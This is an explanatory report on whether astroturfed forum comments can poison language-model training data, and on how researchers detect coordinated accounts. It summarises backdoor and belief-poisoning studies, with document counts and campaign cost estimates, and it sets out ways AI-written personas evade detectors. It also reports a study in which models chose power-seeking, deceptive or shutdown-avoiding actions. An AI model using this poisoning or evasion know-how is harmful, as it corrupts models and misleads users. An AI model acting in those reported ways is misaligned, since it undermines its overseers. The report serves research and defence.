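Olmo 3's main pretraining data has no separate Reddit source, but Reddit does appear in midtraining, a shorter stage that uses 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to turn posts and comments from academically relevant subreddits into multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9% of that stage. The choice of subreddits probably keeps out most product promotion. But if a comment is wrong, GPT-4o mini could write a question that has the error as its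 correct answer.

Text that companies license from Reddit doesn't go through web crawling or text extraction, so the first two HALFLIFE factors should be close to 1 for any comment that stays up until the buyer receives it. The remaining factor depends on the buyer's filters, which outsiders can't inspect. A planted Reddit comment could therefore have a much better chance of entering a licensed corpus than the 0.13% estimated for attempted placements across the web, unless the buyer filters Reddit more strictly.

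## What planted text does to a trained model's beliefs

A planted comment that gets into a training corpus may have no effect on the finished model. How much planted text it takes to change a model depends on what the text is meant to do. A backdoor takes very little, because it responds to a rare trigger and nothing else in the corpus contradicts it. That result is easy to misapply to beliefs about a known product or event, because planted text about those subjects competes with everything else the corpus contains on them.

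### Why 250 documents can install a backdoor

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

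The researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

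A simplified picture of training helps explain why extra clean text made so little difference. Suppose k passages in a corpus continue some context with a planted claim, and m passages continue the same context in another way. The training loss is lowest when the model gives the planted claim a probability of

k / (k + m)

For a trigger that appears nowhere else, m is zero, so the probability is 1 however large the corpus is. If 250 planted comments call one dehumidifier quieter than its rival and 4,750 other passages call it louder, the planted claim gets a probability of 5%. Doubling the number of other passages lowers that to about 2.6%. Real models don't match this calculation exactly, because they generalise between differently worded passages and need repeated exposure before they learn anything.

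The poisoned documents were also much longer than the comments in the inclusion test by Graf and colleagues, averaging 1,680 tokens against about 50. It would take about 8,400 such comments to match the 420,000 tokens in 250 poisoned documents. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviour needs more data. They didn't test whether their backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The earlier figure of 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into a corpus is therefore an estimate for a backdoor, not for how many comments would make a model prefer a brand.

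### Planting a preference between rival companies

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested beliefs as well as backdoors. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them from planted text. The planted text was made up of conversations in which an assistant always preferred the same item in a pair. Fifty pairs were rival products, such as HP and Epson printers, and another fifty were factual comparisons in which the assistant always chose the wrong answer.

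To test a preference, the researchers asked the model a new question about the pair and compared the probabilities it gave to two prepared answers, one favouring each side. The models still leaned towards the planted side after two further rounds of training, one on example conversations and one on human preferences. One 7-billion-parameter model, asked whether Texas is larger than California, answered that Texas is slightly smaller. The paper shows the size of the overall effect only in charts. Its abstract also reports success with just 0.001% of the training data, but only for a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish.

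Graf and colleagues tested beliefs with planted text that was rarer and closer to real comments. They planted preferences for Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions and answers favouring the first company, planted 40 of them and kept 20 for testing. They set the token poison rate, the fraction of training tokens that come from planted text, at 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1%. After pretraining, they instruction-tuned every model, training it further on example requests and responses that contained no planted text.

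A model's score is the percentage of tests in which it gave the planted preference a higher probability than the same answer with the company names swapped. An unbiased model would score about 50%. In this table, the first figure in each cell is the score before instruction tuning and the second is the score after it:

| Parameters | No planted text | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
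| 65 million | 55.3 / 56.5 | 58.3 / 58.2 | 64.8 / 62.0 | 73.9 / 63.9 |
| 150 million | 53.2 / 55.1 | 57.9 / 58.2 | 69.2 / 60.4 | 73.3 / 60.6 |
| 260 million | 53.3 / 54.8 | 59.8 / 59.0 | 68.4 / 57.7 | 73.0 / 59.7 |
| 709 million | 52.1 / 53.5 | 63.2 / 55.0 | 69.8 / 56.2 | 72.9 / 54.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5 / 51.3 | 63.7 / 53.6 | 71.2 / 54.6 | 71.5 / 54.0 |

Before instruction tuning, the highest rate raised scores by 19 to 21 points in models of every size. Tuning then removed most of this effect, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. The remaining 1 to 3 points in those two models are weak evidence of any lasting preference, because there were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies.

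The layout of the planted text also mattered. The figures above come from text written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Text with no labels, the closest of the three layouts to an ordinary comment, had almost the same effect on the 1.3-billion-parameter model before tuning (18 points), but no effect after it.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found lasting preferences in models of up to 7 billion parameters. If Zhang and colleagues divided the planted text equally among their 100 pairs, each pair had about a million tokens. Graf and colleagues used about 52 million tokens for a single pair in their largest model at the highest rate. The two groups used different data for the later training, which may explain the discrepancy, but neither group tested this.

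### How much text a comment campaign could plant

The token poison rate that a campaign could reach depends on four quantities:

r = N × s × t / T

Here N is the number of comments posted, s is the share that survive text extraction and filtering, t is the number of tokens in each comment, and T is the number of tokens in the corpus. From Graf and colleagues' inclusion test, s is about 4% for pages that already accept comments (0.719 × 0.055), and t is about 50. If the corpus has 5 trillion tokens, each comment posted adds two tokens to it on average:

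| Comments posted | Planted tokens in the corpus | Token poison rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.0000004% |
| 1 million | 2 million | 0.00004% |
| 25 million | 50 million | 0.001% |
| 2.5 billion | 5 billion | 0.1% |

A campaign of a million comments would reach only 1/25 of the lowest rate in the training experiments. Reaching that rate would take 25 million comments, which would cost $175 million at the $7 that one seller charges for a Reddit comment, although software that posts automatically would be far cheaper. The estimate assumes that moderators remove nothing and that each surviving comment appears once. If a developer bought comments through a licensed feed and kept them all, each would add 50 tokens, and a million would be enough to reach 0.001%.

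This comparison may be too reassuring, because the amount of planted text may matter more than the rate. The 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens at a rate of 0.01%, and the 709-million-parameter model on about 284,000 at 0.001%. Before instruction tuning, the effects were similar, at 9.5 and 11.1 points, despite the tenfold difference in rate. The simplified picture of competing passages doesn't predict this similarity. One possible reason is that few web pages compare these companies so directly, so the planted text would have little competition even in the larger corpus.

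If the same held for commercial models, about 140,000 posted comments might shift one before instruction tuning. But the largest corpus in the experiment had only 52 billion tokens, about 1% of the size assumed here, and after tuning, the effect on the 709-million-parameter model was just 1.5 points. The experiment also reused the same 40 texts, repeating each about 260 times for the largest model at the lowest rate. Nobody knows whether a real campaign, with its varied wording, would have a larger or smaller effect.

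### When a false answer doesn't become a false decision

A preference between two sentences is a narrow test of belief. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether models also act on what they have learned. They further trained eight existing models on text that included 1,000 false statements about each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Matched control models were trained on text with true statements in the same places. The exposure was extremely heavy, with false statements making up about 35% of the training tokens in the two models for which the paper gives a figure.

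The researchers first tested this directly by comparing how likely the models were to complete a sentence with the true capital or the false one. The models favoured the false capital in 95.8–100% of cases.

The second test was a guessing game that never appeared in training. Eight city cards lay on a board that the model couldn't see. The model answered seven questions, each asking whether the country's capital was one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picked the card that best fit the answers, so any difference in which card was picked had to come from the model's answers.

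False training raised the share of games that ended on the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B favoured the false capital in 99.4% of direct tests, but only 2.8% of its games ended there, compared with 1.1% after truthful training. The game's rule hides some of the models' errors because it can correct one wrong answer out of seven, but the gap was there before the rule was applied. On a single question that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model gave the answer that fit the false capital on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% after truthful training.

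False training also caused errors with no obvious connection to the planted claim. Gemma-2-9B picked the right card in 88.1% of games after truthful training and 61.7% after false training. More than half of that drop came from picking cities that were neither the true capital nor the planted one. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the planted one, together they can point to a third city.

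A model could also answer the direct question correctly and still choose the planted city in a decision. At a lower dose, the smallest model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. But those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the truthfully trained model chose correctly and the falsely trained model chose the planted city. A developer who checks for planted claims by asking about them could therefore overestimate the damage to some decisions and miss it in others.

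Later training on true statements corrected one small model's answers more reliably than its decisions. Tian and Rizoiu first trained the model on data in which false statements replaced true ones, then trained it on the true ones. It favoured the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct tests but won only 10.8% of games, slightly below chance. A control model that had never read the false statements won 88.4% after the same corrective training. The damage was much smaller in a version that had read the false statements alongside true ones, which is closer to what happens with planted comments. That version won 82.7% of games after correction.

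### What models kept from real Facebook posts

Tian and Rizoiu also trained a small model on real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales took legal action, including cautions, against 183 people over fire-related offences, and charged 24 for allegedly lighting fires deliberately. Facebook posts falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson.

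The researchers added 100 passages based on the posts to a short training run, where they made up 1.76% of the tokens. They then asked the model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Fifteen of the 36 answers asserted that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answered prompts that didn't mention arson. The count varied between the three training runs, which produced 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12.

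Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure of 183. Others said that police had arrested 13 or 133 people. To find out which part of the posts taught the claim, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately:

| Number in the passages | Legal wording in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 0% |
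| 24 | Arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Each row covers only 12 answers, but the model clearly learned the false story from the false wording, whatever number came with it. Someone who audits a model by searching its answers for a campaign's exact figures or phrases could miss the false claim.

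Reliable text in the prompt suppressed the story. When the researchers supplied the correct legal categories, none of the model's 12 answers asserted that anyone had been arrested for arson, although three still gave the wrong number of charges. A chatbot that retrieves a good source might therefore avoid repeating a falsehood that remains in its weights.

### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

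The bushfire model gave up its claim when it was shown better evidence, but a model can also defend a false fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured what they call belief depth, which is how far a belief affects related tasks, survives challenge, and resembles genuine knowledge in the model's internal activity. For each false fact, they generated 40,000 supporting documents, including mock news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

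One of the false facts was that bakers normally cook cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether models relied on it, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told models that their training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Models that had learned false facts in training mostly kept them, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made little difference.

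How deeply a false belief took hold depended strongly on its plausibility. False events that could conceivably have happened took hold deeply, but a model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems and then called it wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. For most claims, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could tell implanted falsehoods from true statements, but it failed on the most plausible ones. A claim that one dehumidifier is quieter than another contradicts no basic knowledge, so it is probably among the easier kinds to implant.

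In the experiments, beliefs usually began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. It made little difference whether the documents attributed claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody, which suggests that a lack of credentials wouldn't necessarily weaken a planted forum comment. Varied documents worked no better than paraphrases when the model was asked directly about the false fact, but they made it much more likely to use that fact in related tasks. A forum campaign could therefore have more effect if its comments made different arguments instead of rewording the same one.

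These amounts don't translate directly into a number of forum posts. The researchers trained a finished model on a mixture in which half the documents supported the false fact, whereas planted comments would be scattered through trillions of tokens and followed by more training. The experiment shows how deeply training can instil a false belief under favourable conditions.

The same models believed false facts much less deeply when the facts were supplied in a prompt. They would use such a fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to deepen these beliefs by training models to accept facts stated in their prompts. This worked better than prompting alone, but the models still abandoned the beliefs more easily when challenged than beliefs trained in from documents. A user may therefore find it easier to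 argue a chatbot out of a claim it has just read in a forum thread than out of one it learned in training.

### Discussion of AI in the training data

Pretraining text can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse when they are trained on a lot of text about badly behaved AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them thousands of scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a harmful one that would help an AI gain power, deceive people or avoid being shut down.

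A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding invented documents about harmful AI, at about 1% of all tokens, raised the rate to 51%, while the same amount of text about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Removing most discussion of AI from the corpus lowered the rate from 45% to 31%. On a second set of questions, which had no matching documents, the documents about harmful AI made no difference, but those about well-behaved AI reduced harmful choices from 40% to 6%.

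Some of these effects lasted through later training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on positive stories chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on negative stories also behaved slightly better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to the negative stories may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to remove.

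The findings give little reason to fear a campaign of gloomy comments about AI. The harmful stories made up one per cent of the training tokens, or more than 5 billion, yet they had only a small effect, which later training reversed. The benefit of positive text may be fragile as well. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examined a similar method of adding documents about desirable behaviour towards the end of pretraining. In one of its tests, a tiny fraction of later training data that suggested a different motive erased the effect.

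### Evidence from deployed models

No documented case shows that astroturfed forum posts changed a deployed model's beliefs through its training data. Such a case would be hard to prove, because outsiders can't inspect most commercial corpora or retrain the model without the posts.

The closest evidence concerns government-controlled news. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected for an official app. They found long passages matching these articles in 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus. That is 1.64% of the documents, and about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%.

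Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the text had spread through copies on other sites. Some of this resembles astroturfing, because the state's scripts appeared in commercial newspapers as if each paper had written its own story. But the writers weren't posing as ordinary members of the public, and the state was trying to influence human readers.

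Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the material, to see whether the models had probably been trained on it. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The researchers then further pretrained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect.

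Commercial models also answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to answer more favourably in that language when the country's media was more tightly controlled. Censorship or ordinary differences between languages could explain part of this. The researchers say that none of their studies is decisive on its own, and they think the influence so far has been unintentional.

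The original tests date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, reports that the main patterns also hold for newer models, which complete the state-media phrases much more often than the older ones did. Newer models are also larger and memorise more, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean state media has become more influential.

Planted text can make up a larger share of what a model reads on one subject or in one language than of the whole corpus. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, a language with comparatively little text online. A forum campaign aimed at a data void, a subject with little text online, could likewise supply a large share of what a model reads about it.

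## How researchers and platforms detect coordinated accounts

A paid comment may look exactly like a sincere one, so researchers mostly look for astroturfing in the behaviour of groups. If one organiser runs twenty accounts, those accounts will probably visit the same threads, promote the same things or post at similar times more often than twenty strangers would. Researchers can measure that difference without knowing who wrote a comment or whether it is true.

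*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) reviews 125 papers on the subject. Many of the methods it describes build a coordination network, a graph linking accounts whose actions are more alike than independent users' would be. Two accounts can be linked even if they have never replied to each other, which is useful because an organiser may keep them from interacting.

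### Building a coordination network

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general procedure. The researcher first chooses a trace that a campaign would probably leave, such as sharing the same links, posting near-identical text, posting within the same half-hour or, on a forum, commenting or voting in the same threads. The researcher then lists the items each account acted on and compares every pair of lists, giving less weight to items that many people acted on. Finally, the researcher drops the weak connections between accounts and looks for clusters in what remains.

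Suppose a home-improvement forum has 1,000 active accounts, and the trace is commenting in a thread. Half the accounts comment in the weekly chat, and every other thread has ten commenters. Four of the accounts have these lists:

| Account | Threads it commented in |
| --- | --- |
| A | Weekly chat, mould, condensation, window seals |
| B | Weekly chat, mould, condensation, bathroom fans |
| C | Weekly chat, paint |
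| D | Weekly chat, carpets |

A common way to weight each thread is

w = ln(N / n)

where N is the number of accounts on the forum and n is the number that commented in the thread. The weekly chat gets a weight of ln(1,000/500) = 0.69, and each of the other threads gets ln(1,000/10) = 4.61. The similarity of two accounts is then

similarity = (sum of w² over shared threads) / √(sum of w² over one account's threads × sum of w² over the other's)

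This is 1 for accounts with identical lists and 0 for accounts with no thread in common. For A and B it is (0.48 + 21.2 + 21.2) / (0.48 + 3 × 21.2), or 0.67. The weights matter most for the other pairs:

| Pair | Similarity if all threads count equally | Similarity with weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| C and D | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Any other pair | 0.35 | 0.01 |

C and D look fairly similar without weights just because both visited the busiest thread on the forum, and only A and B stand out once weights are added.

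The researcher must also check whether A and B could have matched by chance. Suppose the forum has 300 small threads and every account comments in three of them at random. The probability that a given pair shares two or more threads is only about 2 in 10,000, but 1,000 accounts form 499,500 pairs, so about 100 pairs would do so by chance. Real users also choose threads that interest them, so two people with damp flats may both comment in several threads about damp. Two shared threads are therefore weak evidence of coordination, but a dozen accounts that repeatedly comment in the same obscure threads would be much harder to explain.

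Researchers use different methods to decide which links are strong enough to keep. In three of their five case studies, all on Twitter, Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.5% or 1% of links and checked the resulting clusters by hand. They suggested shuffling the data in future work to see how much similarity arises by chance, as Vijeh did with the knife forums.

Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, objected that any fixed cut-off is arbitrary. They used an existing statistical filter that compares each link with the account's other links. If an account has k links with a total strength of s, the filter calculates for a link of strength w

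p = (1 − w/s)^(k − 1)

The value p is the probability that a link would take up at least its share of an account's total if that total were divided at random. For an account with ten links, a link that makes up half the total has a p of 0.002, so the filter keeps it. A link that makes up a tenth has a p of 0.39, so the filter drops it unless it makes up a large enough share of the other account's total. Nizzoli and colleagues then raised the required similarity step by step and recorded which clusters remained. This gave each group a degree of coordination instead of a yes or no.

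The simplest way to find clusters is to group all accounts that are linked, directly or through other accounts. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three form one cluster, even if A and C have nothing in common. Other algorithms divide a large network into groups that have many links inside them and few between them.

Most of the studies that Mannocci and colleagues reviewed rely on a single kind of action, usually sharing the same post. Researchers also have no agreed model of how similarly independent users would behave, so "stronger than chance" means different things in different studies.

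### Tests against known campaigns

To measure how many of a campaign's accounts a method catches, researchers need a campaign whose accounts they already know. In *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019) studied such a campaign, the South Korean secret service's covert attempt to influence the 2012 presidential election. Investigators had recovered the account names from agents' laptops.

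The same researchers later tried their method on campaigns that Twitter had disclosed. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) focuses on 33 campaigns that had each produced at least 50,000 tweets. The researchers linked two accounts if they posted the same message within a minute of each other, or if they reposted the same messages within a minute at least ten times. An account with any such link counted as detected. On average, this simple rule caught 74% of the accounts in a campaign.

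For six cases, the researchers also sampled ordinary users from the target country, matched to the campaign accounts by how much they posted. In the Russian campaign aimed at the United States, the rule caught more than 80% of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flagged about 1% of the ordinary users.

Schoch and colleagues attribute the pattern to how such campaigns employ people. Hired posters don't care about the cause, and their employer can't check how much effort went into each message, so they copy and paste. They also tend to post during office hours and take weekends off, while ordinary users are more active in the evening.

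The 74% may be too high for campaigns in general. Twitter didn't reveal how it found the accounts, and if it used similar methods, the test partly measures whether two similar methods agree. The South Korean accounts avoid this problem, but they are only one case. Campaigns also differ in how their accounts share links. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* reports that accounts in Chinese and Iranian campaigns disclosed in 2019 rarely or never shared the same links at short intervals, although accounts in later campaigns from both countries did.

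### TrollMagnifier on Reddit

Forum posters seldom repeat one another word for word, so Saeed, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *TROLLMAGNIFIER*, looked for other signs of coordination. They started with 335 accounts, active between 2015 and 2018, that Reddit had identified as sponsored by Russia. Compared with random accounts in the same subreddits, these accounts were more likely to comment on one another's posts, appear in the same threads, and submit posts with the same title. The titles often matched because the accounts had shared the same article, and Reddit uses an article's headline as the default title.

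The researchers then searched an archive of Reddit for accounts that had commented on a known troll's post or submitted a post with the same title. This gave them 53,763 candidates. They trained a classifier on the 335 known trolls and 335 of the candidates, using nine measures such as the account's age and the share of its comments that appeared in threads the trolls had joined. None of the measures used the wording of comments.

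In repeated tests on accounts held out of training, the best version caught 97.7% of the trolls (its recall), and 97.8% of the accounts it flagged were trolls (its precision). Saeed and colleagues then ran it on all the candidates, and it flagged 1,248 new accounts.

Nobody knows how many of the flagged accounts were trolls. Saeed and colleagues report that 66% showed at least one suspicious sign, but one of the signs was using any of ten words typical of the known trolls, including "people", "money" and "news". The other signs were a suspended or deleted account, deleted posts, and an account created on the same day as a known troll's. At most 54% of the flagged accounts showed any of these other signs, and many honest users also delete comments.

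The timing evidence is better, because the daily rise and fall in the flagged accounts' posting had a correlation of 0.5 with that of the known trolls, compared with 0.07 for unflagged accounts. Some of that similarity may arise because the classifier was more likely to flag accounts that had joined the trolls' threads or shared their articles.

To look for missed trolls, two of the researchers read the posts of 20 unflagged accounts, and one of them judged that two of the accounts looked like trolls. The paper reports this as a false-negative rate of 10%, but a false-negative rate is the share of all trolls that the system misses. If 10% of the unflagged accounts were trolls, the system would have missed more than 5,000 trolls, about four times the number of accounts it flagged. A sample of 20 is too small to support either estimate.

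TrollMagnifier also needs a list of known accounts to start from, which a moderator facing a new marketing campaign will seldom have.

### Fans and activists coordinate too

In their study of the 2019 British election, Nizzoli and colleagues compared the 10,782 accounts that reposted most by looking at the posts they had in common. The large Labour and Conservative clusters contained a few tightly coordinated accounts and many loosely coordinated ones. In three small groups, almost all the accounts were tightly coordinated. One group campaigned for women affected by a rise in the state pension age, another opposed a tax known as the loan charge, and the third attacked Labour over antisemitism. The study gives no reason to doubt that the pension and tax campaigners were real people with a grievance.

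Bot detectors don't reliably identify coordinated accounts. Nizzoli and colleagues found almost no relationship between an account's degree of coordination and its score on a bot detector. In two of the three cases where Pacheco and colleagues could check, most coordinated accounts had scores typical of humans.

Pacheco and colleagues also looked for accounts that used the same sequence of hashtags on the same day. The largest cluster on one day in October 2018 had 404 accounts, all posting through an app that sent Donald Trump a tweet on the user's behalf whenever somebody died from gun violence. The app was designed to coordinate the messages, but users could have signed up because they agreed with them.

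Researchers disagree about how often a detector can separate genuine groups from astroturfing. Nizzoli and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Luis Vargas, Patrick Emami and Patrick Traynor, which found that existing measures of coordination could not reliably tell them apart. Schoch and colleagues replied that the study had chosen the wrong comparison groups, because members of Congress, British MPs and academics don't post like the citizens a campaign imitates. Staff often run the politicians' accounts, for example. In their own test, participants in a German campaign encouraging COVID-19 vaccination posted identical messages at nearly the same time no more often than random users did.

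Both findings are plausible. Real supporters rarely post the same sentence within a minute of each other, so a strict rule doesn't flag most of them. A looser rule based on shared topics or threads catches more careful campaigns, but it also flags groups like the pension campaigners.

Platforms disagree about what to prohibit. In 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve seats they didn't intend to use at a Trump rally in Tulsa. According to Mannocci and colleagues, Facebook's head of security said the company wouldn't have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because it involved no fake accounts and didn't aim to mislead Facebook's users. Google and Twitter classed a pro-Chinese network known as Spamouflage as an influence operation, whereas Reddit considered the network's posts poor and one-sided but not against its rules.

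A coordination network can show that forty accounts praising a dehumidifier act together. To show that they are astroturfing, someone also has to find out who runs or pays them and whether the accounts hide that connection.

### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

When coordinated accounts are rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose 1% of a million accounts are coordinated, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 coordinated accounts and 19,800 of the 990,000 others, so only about 31% of the 28,800 flagged accounts are coordinated.

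In general, if π is the share of accounts that are coordinated, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The last row of this table uses roughly the rates that Schoch and colleagues found for the Russian campaign in the United States:

| Accounts coordinated | Recall | False-positive rate | Accounts flagged per million | Share of flagged accounts that are coordinated |
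| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90% | 2% | 28,800 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2% | 20,880 | 4% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 17,900 | 45% |

TrollMagnifier achieved 97.8% precision in a test in which half the accounts were trolls. It wrongly flagged about 2.2% of the ordinary accounts in that test, or seven or eight out of 335. At that rate, it would flag about 1,180 of the 53,763 candidates even if none of them were trolls, and it actually flagged 1,248. The real error rate could be much lower, since the estimate rests on so few mistakes. But the precision score alone gives little reason to think that most of the 1,248 were trolls.

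Combining signals can help a great deal. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates as the one in the first row but makes unrelated mistakes. The two detectors would both flag 8,100 of the coordinated accounts and only 396 of the others, raising the precision to 95%. In practice, the mistakes are often related. Someone who collects one brand of knife may visit the same threads as other collectors and use the same product names, so both detectors could wrongly flag her.

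The acceptable error rate also depends on how the results are used. A developer filtering a training corpus can accept more false positives than a platform banning users, because wrongly removing a comment loses only a few dozen tokens, while a wrongful ban takes away someone's account.

### What AI-written personas change

Schoch and colleagues' method works because people hired to post avoid the effort of writing something new each time. But a language model can write a thousand different comments at almost no cost and give each account its own history and manner.

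For about four months, beginning in late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write comments for accounts on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. They didn't tell the forum's members or moderators. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some in the voice of an invented person, such as a trauma counsellor. For some replies, another model first guessed the recipient's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

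In a draft summary, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate, and that no user had said they suspected AI wrote them. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers then decided not to publish, so outsiders can't properly check the figures. Reddit banned the accounts and said it had detected many of them itself.

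The experiment is good evidence that an AI persona can pass as a person among people who read and argue carefully. It is weaker evidence about coordination, because the accounts argued against whatever each original poster believed instead of all promoting one claim.

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested coordination directly by adding AI-written campaigns to a dataset of 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app on which channels broadcast posts to subscribers. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. Every fake channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, along with posts promoting an invented story.

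The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen campaign channel above a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Signal | Easy case | AUC | Harder case | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Timing | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
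| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One campaign post a day, no distinctive names | 0.87–0.94 |

Shared links also identified a campaign perfectly until it stopped using them. The organiser loses nothing by rewording posts, spreading them out and dropping links, so none of these signals offers much protection on its own.

Comparing the meanings of posts worked much better. The detector converted each post into numbers that represent its meaning, then looked for close matches posted on different channels within six hours of each other. It found busy campaigns even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

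Because ordinary channels outnumber campaign channels, the detector produced many false alarms on quiet campaigns despite its respectable scores. On average, at most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the channels in a quiet campaign with varied personas, an analyst would also flag 16.6% of the ordinary channels. These false alarms affected 30% of the "alternative geopolitics" channels, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. Some groups were small, but the rates probably differed because channels that relay the same news agencies resemble one another.

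Forum marketing can be much less conspicuous than these campaigns. An account that spends months discussing other subjects and then recommends a dehumidifier once would give this kind of detector very little to match. But the fake channels were new, and real ones would have to maintain their cover for longer.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated version of Telegram in which a language model wrote the ordinary channels' posts too. The meaning-based detector did little better than guessing there, with an AUC of about 0.6, because the ordinary channels already sounded alike. Their typical similarity score was about 40 times that of real Telegram channels. The simulation exaggerates the effect by using one model for every channel and giving them all the same news, but it suggests that detection will get harder as honest users let AI write their posts.

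### Signals that are harder to hide

Accounts' posting habits over time may be harder to disguise than the exact timing of their posts. Yang, Paudel and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook*, call post timing "trivially easy to change" and look instead for unusually regular patterns in how fast and how often accounts share links. Posting during office hours is a similar habit. An organiser who knows about these checks can program more natural schedules, so the checks will probably work best against careless campaigns.

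Shared targets are harder to hide than shared wording. A campaign can keep rewording its praise, but its accounts eventually have to name the product, join threads where buyers will see it, or vote for comments that mention it. An organiser can make each account less conspicuous by spreading this activity over more accounts and a longer period, but that makes the campaign slower and more expensive. Real fans have the same targets, so shared targets alone don't show that accounts are coordinated.

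Coordinated accounts need devices, internet connections and someone to pay for them. Running fifty accounts from fifty separate phones and connections is possible, but it costs far more than rewording fifty comments. Payment records can identify an organiser outright, which patterns of posts cannot do, but agencies, account sellers and banks usually hold those records. A platform may never see them unless a client complains or an investigator demands them.

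### What only the platform can see

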